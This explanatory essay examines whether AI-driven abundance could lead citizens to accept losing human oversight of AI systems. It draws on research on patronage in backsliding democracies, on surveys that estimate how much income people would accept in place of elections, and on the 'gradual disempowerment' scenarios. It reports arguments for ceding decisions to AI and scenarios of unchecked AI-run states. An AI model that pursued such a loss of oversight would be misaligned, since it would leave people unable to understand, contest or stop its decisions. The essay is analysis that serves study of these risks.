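# Whether AI-delivered abundance could buy public tolerance for lost human oversight

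## How benefits can sustain the loss of political checks, and the same argument for AI

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the media or other checks on its power. Leaders who do this often stay popular, and the usual explanation is partly that voters are slow to punish leaders who provide growth, cheap goods or cash transfers. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make a similar bargain possible. It could bring abundance, meaning cheap or free services, growth from higher productivity and cash payments to citizens. People who enjoy those benefits might then accept losing human oversight, meaning their practical ability to understand, challenge, correct and stop what AI systems and their operators do.

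Suppose that some years from now a family pays almost nothing for medical advice, tutoring and legal help, and its income is well above what it was ten years earlier. An AI system also sets the family's tax bill and decides how many hours of home care a disabled son receives. One month the hours drop by half. The parents appeal, another AI system rejects the appeal within a minute, and the official named on the letter cannot explain how the decision was made. The parents are unhappy with this, but they would still not vote for a party that promised to switch the AI systems off.

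Nobody appears to have tested this claim as a whole, but there is evidence on parts of it. Much of that evidence comes from countries where elected governments handed out benefits while dismantling checks on their own power.

### Four links from a benefit to a lost check

Democracies backslide in two main ways, according to The Conversation's *Many once-democratic countries continue to backslide, becoming less free*. Leaders pass laws that strengthen the executive against parliament and the courts, and they make it harder for opposition parties to compete. Such leaders also erode press freedom and civic participation (Klasnja, Hollyer and Titiunik, 2023). Leaders who weaken checks to gain power are called aggrandizers. Many also practise patronage, which researchers often call clientelism. They give people benefits in return for political support, or threaten to withdraw benefits from those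 who don't provide it. The usual examples are Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Vladimir Putin in Russia, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

The argument that patronage sustains backsliding has four links:

1. A benefit arrives, such as a pension, a tax rebate or a public job.
2. People credit it to the ruler.
3. They fear losing it if the ruler falls, or if he finds out that they oppose him.
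4. They stop punishing him for removing checks.

The governments of Turkey and Hungary both increased benefits before elections. Before the May 2023 election, Erdoğan raised the minimum wage repeatedly and dropped a retirement-age requirement, which let two million people retire on a pension. Before the 2022 election, Orbán gave tax rebates to families with children, extra pay to the armed forces and an income-tax exemption to workers under 25. His approval afterwards was around 57 per cent. However, The Conversation gives nationalism as much weight as money in explaining both men's popularity, and Erdoğan won despite a weak economy and high inflation. Spending and popularity rose together, which suggests but does not establish that the spending made them more popular.

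*The Authoritarian Appeal in Backsliding Democracies* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) explains how credit for a strongman's achievements turns into fear of losing them. Citizens judge strongmen on results, and where a leader has delivered stability, growth and national pride, they shy away from any alternative that might put those at risk. On this account, nobody has to threaten voters, because they already prefer the leader they know.

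Corvinus University's *Patronized agents* describes a working paper by the economist Balázs Reizer and co-authors on workfare in the Hungarian countryside, a programme of public-works jobs for people without other employment. They found that the government distributed the jobs across settlements in a way that suited the ruling party, Fidesz, and that the programme won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally. Using geographical boundaries to compare otherwise similar places, they found that the extra votes came from the threat of losing the work, not from the programme's popularity. Fear of losing a benefit can therefore sustain support for a ruler without gratitude, so a survey of affection for him doesn't measure how secure he is.

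Such threats are hard to measure because people hesitate to admit to them. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young therefore used list experiments in 93 Hungarian villages. As ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary* explains, respondents say how many items on a list are true without saying which. Some lists include the sensitive item and others omit it, and the difference between their average counts gives an estimate of how common the practice is. *Dependency Is the System* (Fehér, 2026) reports that Mares and Young estimated that five to seven per cent of respondents came under direct pressure of this kind in the 2014 elections. That share is small even in the countryside, and it cannot by itself account for a national majority.

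Fehér's larger claim is that making voters dependent matters more than buying their votes. He draws on a 2026 documentary whose makers collected testimony in dozens of villages, where mayors loyal to the government reportedly gave firewood to people who voted as the mayors wanted and made public jobs depend on loyalty. The director, Áron Tímár, had set out to film vote-buying and concluded that "the money is just the icing on the cake". Fehér has a stake in this reading because he sits on the board of a group that campaigns for an unconditional basic income, though the workfare study also supports it.

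In 2004 Venezuela's Chávez government gave its bureaucracy a list of the several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him. In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list to household surveys and found that identified opponents' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. They did not measure how many other Venezuelans kept quiet after seeing this punishment. Such punishment is not unusual in clientelism, where research noted by Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi suggests that threats may be as common as gifts.

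There are reasons to be cautious about the chain. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that economic disappointment poorly explains why backsliding began in many of the twelve countries it examines. Poland, for example, had a strong economic record before its backsliding began in 2015. The essay puts more weight on the failure to constrain ambitious leaders. That explanation concerns how such leaders come to erode democracy, while the four links concern why voters keep them, so both could be right. The bargain can also fail. Project Syndicate's *Why Are Illiberal Democrats Popular?* warned that authoritarian rule would undermine the economic policies that made such leaders popular, and in April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Orbán after sixteen years.

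### Which links change with AI

| Link | Under patronage | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit arrives | Pensions, tax rebates, public jobs | Cheap services, growth, perhaps cash payments |
| People credit someone | The ruler or his party | Developers, the government, or nobody in particular |
| People fear losing it | An official can cut off a known opponent | The service may disappear for everyone if society restricts the AI |
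| People stop defending checks | They re-elect the aggrandizer | They stop demanding explanations, appeals and a way to stop the system |

In the AI version of the argument, the step in which people receive a benefit changes least. The step in which they credit someone for it changes a good deal, because cheap medical advice from an app isn't visibly tied to a politician. A government or a company could claim the credit. People could also come to see the service as they see electricity, feeling no gratitude to anyone for it but objecting strongly to outages.

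Fear also plays a different role in the case of AI. Recipients of Hungarian public-works jobs could lose them by withholding support. Most AI services currently carry no such condition, and a person can denounce an AI company and still use its product. The remaining fear is that tighter control would make services slower, more expensive or worse. This is closer to the caution that Democracy Paradox describes than to the villagers' fear of losing their jobs, and nobody knows whether it would be as strong.

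Tolerating AI also differs from tolerating a leader who amasses power. Voters can punish the leader at a scheduled election by voting for someone else, but they may never get to vote on AI systems, which tax offices, hospitals and companies adopt one contract at a time.

### Prosperity with less influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could erode human influence while living standards hold up. It starts from the premise that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both need people to do the work. In the United States, labour receives around 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending, much of it out of those wages, makes up around 70 per cent. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen an economy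 without it.

They apply the same reasoning to government. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, most of whom comply voluntarily. That need gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI systems produce most economic output, tax revenue comes mainly from AI profits, and the state gains less from educating its citizens or keeping them productive. If AI also takes over much of policing and administration, the government depends less on officers who might refuse an order. The state then loses less by rolling back civil liberties, because the people who lose them contribute little that it needs.

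The existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on resource income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states are freer to ignore the public, and that they use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the military. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on jobs and services for citizens. These two Gulf states are the more instructive comparison because they show that a state can need little tax from its citizens and still keep them comfortable.

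*Gradual Disempowerment* calls that comfortable condition relative disempowerment. People stay well off in absolute terms while losing influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, people could still receive income through share ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, and oversight boards would need more AI to review those systems' work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, sums up this political strand as an effective AI-run state with no mechanisms of democratic participation.

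Prosperity could mask the shift because the figures people use to judge a government, such as GDP growth, crime rates and waiting times, would all be improving. None of them measures whether anyone can overturn a decision. Redistribution is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but once the state becomes the main distributor of AI wealth, it has economic leverage over people who used to have some over it. One participant in an online debate about the paper illustrated the difference by comparing a worker who loses her savings but can still earn with a pensioner who loses her pension and may starve.

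All of this is reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and his co-authors ran no survey or experiment on how citizens would respond to such a change.

### A state that need not listen, and citizens who do not object

This literature tends to conflate the claim that the state loses its reason to listen to citizens with the claim that citizens lose their wish to object. Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the claim about the state, and the rentier comparison concerns that claim almost entirely. Whether abundance could lead the public to tolerate lost oversight is a question about citizens.

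A state can become financially independent of its citizens without their tolerating the loss of oversight, and they can tolerate that loss while the state still depends on them. A government funded by AI profits might ignore widespread public anger and use automated police to keep order. Conversely, a government that relies on taxpayers might have citizens so pleased with their AI services that nobody asks for an appeals process. The finding that states become less responsive when they tax citizens less is therefore weak evidence of whether those citizens mind. The two conditions could also reinforce each other, because contented people do not defend the arrangements that force a state to listen, and those arrangements may be gone by the time people become discontented.

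### Consent, resignation and unawareness

Acquiescence here means not resisting a loss of oversight, and it can come from consent, resignation or unawareness. The parents in the example consent if they know they can no longer challenge decisions about their son's care and judge the cheap services worth it. They are resigned if they hate the loss but believe nothing can be done. They are unaware if they never noticed it, because no decision had gone against them until this month.

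Usage figures, election results and an absence of protest are compatible with unawareness, resignation or consent, so telling these apart requires changing something and watching how people respond. Telling people what they have lost should change the minds of those who were unaware and leave the others roughly where they were. Offering a working remedy, such as a human official who can reverse a decision, should attract people who had been resigned. Consent should weaken as the benefit shrinks.

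Conjoint experiments come closest to measuring consent. In these surveys, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much weight people give each feature. If income is one of the features, researchers can also estimate willingness to pay, which is the income a person would give up to keep something or would need to do without it. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix 2026) estimates this for free elections in eight countries. Every respondent sees the loss described, so the method cannot detect whether people would otherwise be unaware of it.

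The political scientist Javier Corrales, in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, observes that autocratizing leaders work to persuade citizens that resistance is futile. Mexico is a less clear case of resignation. Fehér cites research showing that the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled there for 71 years, controlled access to land, credit and public jobs. Even people who privately opposed the party complied, because their access to these benefits depended on it. They knew what they had lost and disliked it, so their compliance was closer to resignation than to consent, although the party was also actively deterring them from defecting.

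### Is handing over decisions bad in itself?

Much of the worry assumes that people ought to keep these decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted online with long replies from Kulveit and others, disputes that. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what the people they serve want, they could make better decisions than any ministry, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The essay sees nothing wrong with politicians using such systems for legal drafting. It accepts that AI could concentrate power in a small group of capital owners, executives and officials, but doubts that everyone would lose power unless misaligned AI were the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also accepts that some versions could look like utopia, and sees the danger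 in an unintentional handover that few people would endorse.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the government's AI systems would be aligned to. He argued that if they serve the state as an institution, the humans in office end up as rubber stamps, and if they serve a particular president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship. He also argued that formal authority is no protection, pointing to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the King's name but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but a weaker one to Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

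The better reply to the case for delegation is to accept most of it. Someone who hires a lawyer hands over decisions she could not make well herself, but nobody thinks she is disempowered, because she can ask for reasons and dismiss him. Human oversight, as used here, requires that people can find out what is going on, contest it and take the power back, not that they make each decision. Delegation to a capable AI system meets that standard if the means of taking power back work in practice. If they exist only on paper, it does not, however good the system's decisions are. The essay predicts that people will see problems as they emerge and respond in time. That may be right if people notice the problems and still have the means to act, but abundance might put those conditions in doubt.

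### Where the comparison may break

In the patronage cases, people could hold one leader responsible. Hungarians who wanted independent courts again knew whom to vote against, and the same man got the credit for the tax rebates. Firms and agencies adopt AI systems through thousands of separate decisions, with no single leader seeking power. It is unclear whether this makes people slower to object, because they have nobody to blame, or quicker, because they have nobody to be loyal to.

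Patronage also relied on the power to withdraw benefits. Fehér cites a study of Brazil's Bolsa Família programme, which paid cash to tens of millions of poor families. The study found that as the programme expanded, support for clientelistic parties fell and elections became more competitive, apparently because recipients depended less on local bosses. It is unclear whether AI benefits that reach people whatever their politics would make them more tolerant of lost oversight or freer to complain about it.

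Hungarians did vote out their government, after sixteen years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. It is unclear whether lost oversight of AI is easier or harder to recover than a lost political check. An agency can cancel a software contract more easily than a country can rebuild its courts, unless the people who knew how to do the work have gone.

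## How much income people would accept in place of free elections

If material benefits can buy consent to the loss of a political check, there should be some amount of money for which people would give up that check. Nobody appears to have estimated this amount for human oversight of AI, but there are several sets of estimates for free elections. Two come from the social scientists Alicia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix, who surveyed people in three countries in 2021–22 and eight in 2025. The amounts vary enormously between countries. They also rise as people get richer, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that abundance can buy consent.

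### Choosing between two societies

Adserà, Arenas and Boix surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States for *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023). Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. One society might offer the respondent an income 10% above the national average and a public health system but no free elections, while the other might have elections and a lower income. The descriptions also covered the country's average income, how unequal it was, and whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead. The features in this conjoint experiment varied at random, so societies with and without elections were otherwise alike on average.

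Ordinary polls are a poor guide to how much income people would accept in place of free elections. Over 90 per cent of people in most countries say they prefer democracy, but they give up nothing by saying so, and some may hide less respectable opinions. When respondents choose between two societies instead, they can pick the one without elections because incomes are higher there, without having to say that elections don't matter.

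To work out the price, the researchers first estimate how much more often people choose a society when it has free elections. They then estimate how much more often people choose it when their own income there is higher by one national average income. The price is the ratio of the two:

price of elections = (effect of elections ÷ effect of income) × 100

In the American part of the 2025 survey, free elections raised the probability of choosing a society by 26.2 percentage points, and extra income equal to the average monthly income raised it by 21.0 points. The average respondent therefore valued free elections at 125 per cent of the average monthly income (26.2 divided by 21.0 is 1.25), or about $7,500 a month on top of what they would otherwise earn.

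### Brazil, France and the United States

Adserà and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much extra income people would need to accept the loss of free elections. The amount was 168 per cent of average income in Brazil, 236 per cent in France and 219 per cent in the United States. Someone on an average income would therefore need about 2.7 times as much in Brazil, and more than three times as much in France and the United States. In dollars adjusted for purchasing power, the extra income came to $2,141 a month in Brazil, $9,714 in France and $13,165 in the United States.

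They also simulated votes between a democracy and an undemocratic society. When the two were otherwise identical, about 75 per cent of people preferred the democracy, and most of the rest opposed it only weakly. They then raised incomes in the undemocratic society, both for the respondent and for the country as a whole. The undemocratic society won a majority only once incomes had risen by about 400 per cent in Brazil and France, and about 500 per cent in the United States.

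In France, public services reduced support for democracy more than extra income did. Support fell to just over half when the undemocratic society had public health insurance and the democracy did not. When the undemocratic society also rewarded effort over connections, a slight majority of French respondents preferred it, even with no extra income. This matters for AI because many of its expected benefits are services, such as medical advice, rather than cash. But the French already have public health insurance, so their choices reflect the fear of losing a benefit they rely on more than the attraction of gaining one.

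A weakness of the money figures is that the incomes in the descriptions ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody saw an offer to triple their income. The researchers measured responses to these modest differences and assumed that further increases would count for just as much. They tested for loss aversion, found none, and judged a straight line to be a reasonable approximation. If extra income counts for less as people get richer, the estimated price is too low.

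### Eight countries in 2025

Adsera and colleagues offered a much wider range of incomes in their next survey, from about a third of the national average to 2.8 times it. They ran it in spring 2025 with around 2,000 people in most countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore. The Chinese and Indian samples were urban. Respondents now judged eight pairs, and each description also mentioned how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. The July 2026 discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

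The table shows how much income people would accept in place of free elections, as a percentage of their country's average monthly income. The first column of estimates is based on which societies people chose, and the second on their ratings. The last uses only the first pair of societies each respondent saw.

| Country | Effect of elections on choice (percentage points) | Price, from choices | Price, from ratings | Price, first choice only |
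|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 48.0 | 196% | 186% | 237% |
| United States | 26.2 | 125% | 110% | 216% |
| Mexico | 28.8 | 104% | 96% | 254% |
| South Africa | 23.5 | 96% | 70% | 154% |
| Philippines | 18.5 | 78% | 62% | 302% |
| India | 9.9 | 58% | 61% | 145% |
| Singapore | 14.6 | 43% | 49% | 114% |
| China | 8.9 | 26% | 31% | 52% |

The paper's abstract and introduction give different figures. According to the abstract, Chinese respondents would give up elections for a quarter of average income and Americans for twice the average. The introduction puts these figures at a third and apparently three times. Both Chinese figures are defensible, since one fits the choices and the other the ratings. Neither American figure matches the full results, which put the necessary gain at 125 or 110 per cent, and only the first choices come near "twice".

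The price can change a lot when only each respondent's first choice is counted. In the Philippines, elections had about the same effect in the first pair as overall, but income had barely a quarter of its overall effect, so the price came out almost four times as high. Respondents may have learned to think harder about money as they went along, or they may have got tired and begun to compare incomes because that was easy. The first-pair figures are also much less precise, and the Filipino one has a standard error of about 150 percentage points. China's place at the bottom is more reliable than the amounts, because its price is the lowest however the researchers calculate it. Singapore is second lowest in all three price columns, but not when the price is based on ratings of the first pair alone.

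The American price, estimated from ratings in both surveys, fell from 219 per cent in the first to 110 per cent in the second. The second survey used a different panel of respondents and a wider range of incomes, and it gave people one more factor to weigh, so the lower figure does not show that Americans became less attached to elections.

Adsera and colleagues estimated how much each respondent valued elections, income and safety, then examined what explained the differences between people. Country accounted for more than half of the explained variation for elections, but less than a third for income and for safety. Within countries, people who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less. The survey wasn't designed to show why countries differ. Chinese respondents, for example, may care less about elections, may have had no chance to learn what national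 elections are worth, or may be careful about what they tell a pollster. If people value a check on power more after living with it, public support for human oversight of AI may be weak, because few people have knowingly exercised it.

### When everyone gets richer

These amounts are for a rise in the respondent's own income while other incomes in the country stay the same. AI abundance, if it came, would presumably raise many incomes at once, and respondents in several countries liked living in a richer society as well as being richer themselves.

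The results allow a rough estimate of how far the price of giving up free elections falls when national income rises along with personal income. In Mexico, an extra average income for the respondent raised the probability of choosing a society by 27.6 points, and an equal rise in the country's average income raised it by another 34.3 points. Dividing the effect of elections by the sum of these two effects lowers the price from 104 per cent of average income to about 47 per cent. The same method lowers it from 196 to 83 per cent in Argentina and from 58 to 20 per cent in India, but only from 125 to 88 per cent in the United States, where people cared less about national income. Adsera and colleagues do not report these combined figures, which are rough partly because the descriptions varied national income over a much narrower range than personal income. Still, they suggest that widely shared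 prosperity would make up for more of the loss of elections than the prices based on personal income alone imply.

Abundance could also include safety. In Singapore, living in a society where people were rarely, rather than frequently, afraid to walk alone at night was worth about 130 per cent of average income, roughly three times as much as free elections. In China, it was worth more than twice as much as elections. Governments that used AI to reduce crime might therefore win more tolerance than they would through economic gains alone.

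### Why elections cost more to buy from richer people

Adsera and colleagues also compared societies where the respondent would have a below-average income with those where it would be above average. Elections made both groups of societies more attractive by about the same amount, but extra money mattered less at higher incomes. Raising someone's income from half the average to the average added about half a point to a society's rating, while raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average added almost nothing. As a result, people needed about twice as much compensation for losing elections at high incomes as at low ones in the Philippines, and about four times as much in Singapore. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why democracies seldom collapse in rich countries.

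An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Let y be a person's income in multiples of today's national average, and let u(y) be how much that income is worth to her. Elections are worth a fixed amount, v, on top. She will give them up only if her income rises from y to some higher level y′ such that

u(y′) − u(y) ≥ v

Suppose a person with an average income, y = 1, would need three times as much to accept losing free elections. If her utility from income is u(y) = ln(y), then the value she places on free elections is v = ln(3), and she would need her income to triple whatever its starting level. With a starting income of 2, she would need 6, so the extra income required doubles from 2 to 4.

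Now suppose that u(y) = −1/y. Money loses its value faster on this curve, and u approaches zero but never reaches it. The same starting point gives v = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. At an income of 1.2, u is −0.83, and adding 2/3 brings it to −0.17, which corresponds to an income of 6. At 1.5, u is −2/3, so adding 2/3 would bring it to zero, which no income can do.

| Income now | Income needed if u(y) = ln(y) | Income needed if u(y) = −1/y |
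|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | No sum is enough |
| 2 | 6 | No sum is enough |

The survey results are fairly close to these curves, although the researchers fitted neither. For small changes, doubling someone's income doubles the price of elections on the logarithmic curve and quadruples it on the other. The high hypothetical incomes in the survey were on average about twice the low ones, and prices rose two- to fourfold.

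Consent would therefore be harder to buy if AI made people rich before anyone asked for it. But in the 2026 paper, respondents with higher actual incomes cared more about extra income than poorer respondents did. This may be because people who care about money tend to end up with more of it, in which case the argument is unaffected. Or earning more may make people care more about money, in which case growing rich would raise the amount they would accept in place of elections by less than the hypothetical incomes suggest.

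### The cost of getting oversight back

In the example so far, the person still has elections and someone is offering her money to give them up. Her situation is different if elections are already gone and her income depends on their absence.

This example keeps the curve −1/y but lets v stand for human oversight of AI, again worth 2/3. Someone earns 10 times today's average in an economy run by AI systems that nobody oversees, so her position is worth −0.1. If restoring oversight would cut her income to 1, today's average, she would end up with −1 + 0.67 = −0.33, which is worse, so she would leave things as they are. If it would cut her income to 5, she would end up with −0.2 + 0.67 = 0.47 and would accept the loss of income. She would break even at an income of about 1.3.

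Yet if this same person had an income of 10 and still had oversight, no amount of money could persuade her to give it up. Her values are the same in both cases, but the income she would have if she insisted on oversight is different. In this example, anyone who would still have at least 1.5 times today's average income chooses oversight, however rich they could be without it.

Abundance therefore raises the income people would want in exchange for giving up oversight, while dependence on AI can increase the income they would lose by restoring it. If hospitals and tax offices could still work tolerably well with slower, supervised systems, restoring oversight might reduce income from 10 to 8, and most people would accept that. If nobody knew how to run them without the unsupervised systems, income might fall to 1. The example leaves open how dependent on AI people are in practice, and it assumes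 that they judge an income of 5 the same way whether they are rising or falling to it. Adserà and colleagues found no sign of loss aversion in their survey, but their respondents were comparing imaginary incomes and had not got used to living on the higher one.

### Other checks are cheaper than elections

Governments that erode democracy usually keep holding elections while they weaken other checks on their power. In 2024 other researchers used the same method to estimate how much income people would accept in place of each of those checks. They surveyed between 1,500 and 2,300 people in each of seven countries: Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The imaginary countries differed in whether elections were free and fair, whether opposition supporters could demonstrate, and whether the government censored critical media, obeyed court rulings, answered to parliament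 and kept to the law.

In every country, people wanted more extra income to give up free elections than to give up any other check on government. The amount ranged from 60 per cent of average income in Portugal to 197 per cent in Sweden, with Britain at 71 per cent and Spain at 101 per cent. People wanted much less for the other checks. Israelis would give up parliamentary control of the government for an extra 13 per cent of average income, but wanted 90 per cent for elections. In Britain and Portugal, 35 per cent was enough to make up for losing most of the other checks, taken one at a time. Free media and obedience to the courts usually came second and third, with about half the effect of elections on how people rated a country. A thesis from the University of Ottawa likewise found that people give up accountability mechanisms more readily than elections.

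In a simulation, however, it took a bigger rise in income to turn a majority against all five of the other checks together than against free elections. In Sweden the rise needed was around 500 per cent.

### Which of these does oversight of AI resemble?

Most human oversight looks less like elections than like free media and courts, which people would give up for less money. People's ability to understand what an AI system is doing depends on disclosure and on journalists who can report it, so free media is the closest comparison. Challenging a decision and getting it corrected is like taking the government to court and having it obey the ruling. Only the power to stop a system altogether is much like an election, because both can remove whoever or whatever is in charge.

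People may also be more reluctant to give up elections than other forms of oversight because they know elections better. Most adults in a democracy learned about elections at school and have voted or watched an election night, but people who have never needed an appeals process don't notice it. As long as elections continue, people may also feel they still have the final say, even if the ministers they elect can't explain or reverse the AI systems' decisions.

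People might, however, want far more money to give up the right to have a human reconsider their own case than to give up parliamentary scrutiny. The checks in the seven-country survey concern how governments behave towards parliaments, courts and protesters, which many people find remote, whereas a decision about a disabled son's care hours directly affects his parents. Researchers could test this by adding a line to the survey's descriptions, such as whether a human official can overturn decisions made by AI. Until someone does, it is only a reasonable guess that people would price human oversight of AI closer to the cheaper checks than to elections.

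### Hypothetical bargains and gradual losses

All of these figures come from people choosing between hypothetical societies. Respondents were told to assume that prices were the same everywhere, and the income in each description was certain. In real life, people who give up elections also give up their main way of making the government deliver the income it promised. Anyone who thought about that would want more money than the surveys suggest, or would refuse any amount.

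In practice, people are also rarely offered such losses as an explicit trade. Respondents saw the loss and the income side by side, but a family whose tutoring and legal advice get cheaper over ten years does not see a list of the appeals it can no longer make.

Adserà and colleagues argued from their first survey that strong majorities for free elections should make it hard for elected leaders to dismantle democracy while keeping their voters, and that organised minorities and elites are the greater danger. But people would give up the other checks for less money, which weakens this argument because a leader can do a great deal of damage without cancelling an election. Adserà and colleagues also note that voters in experiments with individual candidates tolerate smaller violations of democracy more readily.

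The seven-country survey paper suggests that leaders will meet less resistance if they remove checks one at a time, but its figures don't quite establish this. Someone who wants 35 per cent more income for losing each of five checks wants 175 per cent more for losing all five, whether together or one by one. Going slowly is cheaper only if the same rise in income makes up for several losses. That could happen if people get used to each loss and judge the next one against the comfortable life they have by then. Since AI adoption is also gradual, this would be worth testing, but it would take a study that followed the same people over several years.

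## Whether voters excuse violations by leaders who perform well

Voters in a backsliding democracy choose between candidates, and rarely between keeping elections and having a higher income. One candidate may manage the economy well but show contempt for courts or journalists. If good management led voters to excuse that contempt, a government that delivered AI abundance could weaken human oversight without losing support. Experiments in five countries suggest that voters do not excuse it, but that a reputation for competence can gain a candidate more support than the contempt loses.

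### Competence and violations in five countries

In *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, Frederiksen (2022) ran conjoint experiments with about 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Each respondent saw ten pairs of fictitious candidates and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to support each one. The candidates' parties, policies and behaviour varied at random. Half had endorsed one of four violations: fighting opponents in the streets if provoked, cutting polling stations in areas that support other parties, ignoring rulings by judges appointed by opposing parties, or harassing journalists who protect their sources. The other half had taken the democratic side on one of these questions. Candidates also had good, bad or neutral reputations for handling the economy and for fighting corruption, which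 together placed them on a five-step competence scale.

Undemocratic behaviour lowered a candidate's rating by 0.15 points on average. The penalty was largest in the United States, at 0.20, and smallest in South Korea, at 0.06. Compared with a candidate of average competence, a very competent one scored 0.31 points higher and a very incompetent one 0.25 points lower.

Frederiksen had expected these effects to interact, with the size of the penalty depending on how competent the candidate was, but he found almost no sign of this. For example, a candidate of average competence who had behaved democratically scored 2.72 on average, and adding or subtracting the effects gives the other ratings.

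| Candidate's competence | Democratic behaviour | Undemocratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Very incompetent | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Average | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| Competent | 2.86 | 2.71 |
| Very competent | 3.03 | 2.88 |

Undemocratic behaviour lowers a candidate's score by 0.15 points in every row. If voters excused violations by competent leaders, the very competent violator would score close to 3.03, but she scores 2.88. She still scores higher than a candidate of average competence with a clean record. A merely competent violator ties with that candidate, so on these averages one step up the competence scale makes up for one violation.

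The table uses the same penalty for all candidates, regardless of competence. When Frederiksen let the penalty vary with competence, it was about 0.11 for very incompetent candidates and 0.18 for very competent ones, the opposite of what we would expect if voters excused violations by competent leaders. The difference was clearest in the Czech Republic, where very incompetent candidates lost only about 0.06 points for a violation and very competent ones lost about 0.26.

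Whether a competent leader loses an election over violations therefore depends on the opponent. She is at a disadvantage against an equally competent candidate who respects the rules, but can get away with a violation or two against someone voters expect to mismanage the economy. Similarly, an opposition that could credibly promise the same cheap AI services with a working appeals process would be in a strong position. It would not be if people expected it to make those services worse, however much they disliked losing the appeals.

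These effects are small, with competence and undemocratic behaviour together explaining only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Respondents also only read in a profile that a candidate was "good at handling economic matters", and had no higher income or cheaper services to lose. More generally, *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality* criticises most research in this field for asking about hypothetical behaviour by hypothetical people.

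### An independent check of the results

At a March 2023 event in Nottingham for re-examining published research, Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser reran Frederiksen's code and then rebuilt his analysis from scratch in different software (*Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, 2023). His main figure and the two tables behind it came out exactly the same.

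They also tested whether careless answers could have produced the results. Dropping inattentive respondents, or the fastest and slowest ones, made little difference. Keeping only each person's first two pairs of candidates lowered the average penalty only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14. The income prices for elections were far less robust in a similar test. But Brailey and colleagues recruited no new respondents and did not have the raw data, so they confirmed Frederiksen's calculations but did not show that other people would answer the same way.

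### Which violations voters recognise

The four violations in Frederiksen's study are fairly blatant. Governments that erode democracy often do it through less obvious changes, such as new rules for appointing judges, and voters may not see these as violations.

Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, surveyed 1,979 people in Poland in the summer of 2021, when the Law and Justice party had been weakening courts and public media for about six years. Each respondent chose between parliamentary candidates twelve times. One candidate might want the parties to agree on judges, while another wanted the government or the ruling party's leader to pick them. Respondents also rated how essential different things were to democracy, including civil rights that protect people from the state. Support for consistently liberal candidates over non-liberal ones was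 about 25 per cent higher among the most liberal respondents than among the least liberal.

The less liberal respondents gave less weight to whether a candidate wanted to weaken checks and chose on other grounds, but they did not prefer candidates who wanted to do so. Wunsch and colleagues argue that people's understanding of democracy affects whether they recognise a violation, and respondents' ratings of how democratic each proposal was are consistent with this. The experiment cannot fully separate people who failed to see a violation from people who saw it and did not mind. *Democracy I Like*, a survey experiment in Germany and Poland, supports the argument more directly. It found that citizens defend the institutions they themselves consider important for democracy, whether or not theorists would agree.

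This is a problem for human oversight of AI, because few people would call the right to have an official reverse an automated decision essential to democracy. Voters who would object if a minister ignored a court might see the end of appeals to a human as just a new computer system.

Benefits can also change what people recognise as undemocratic. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) argues that people who want the policy a politician is promoting find reasons to see his undemocratic behaviour as democratic. In his experiment, which he summarises in The Loop's *'Rationalising democracy'*, about 3,300 Americans judged how democratic politicians' fictional acts were and explained their answers. Many convinced themselves that they were getting both the policy and democracy. Someone who does this has not consented to a loss in the sense used here, because wanting the benefit has led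 her to believe that she lost nothing. People seem more receptive to their own excuses than to a politician's. In experiments with about 5,000 people in the United States and Poland, politicians' justifications for seizing control of election results or the media did little to raise support.

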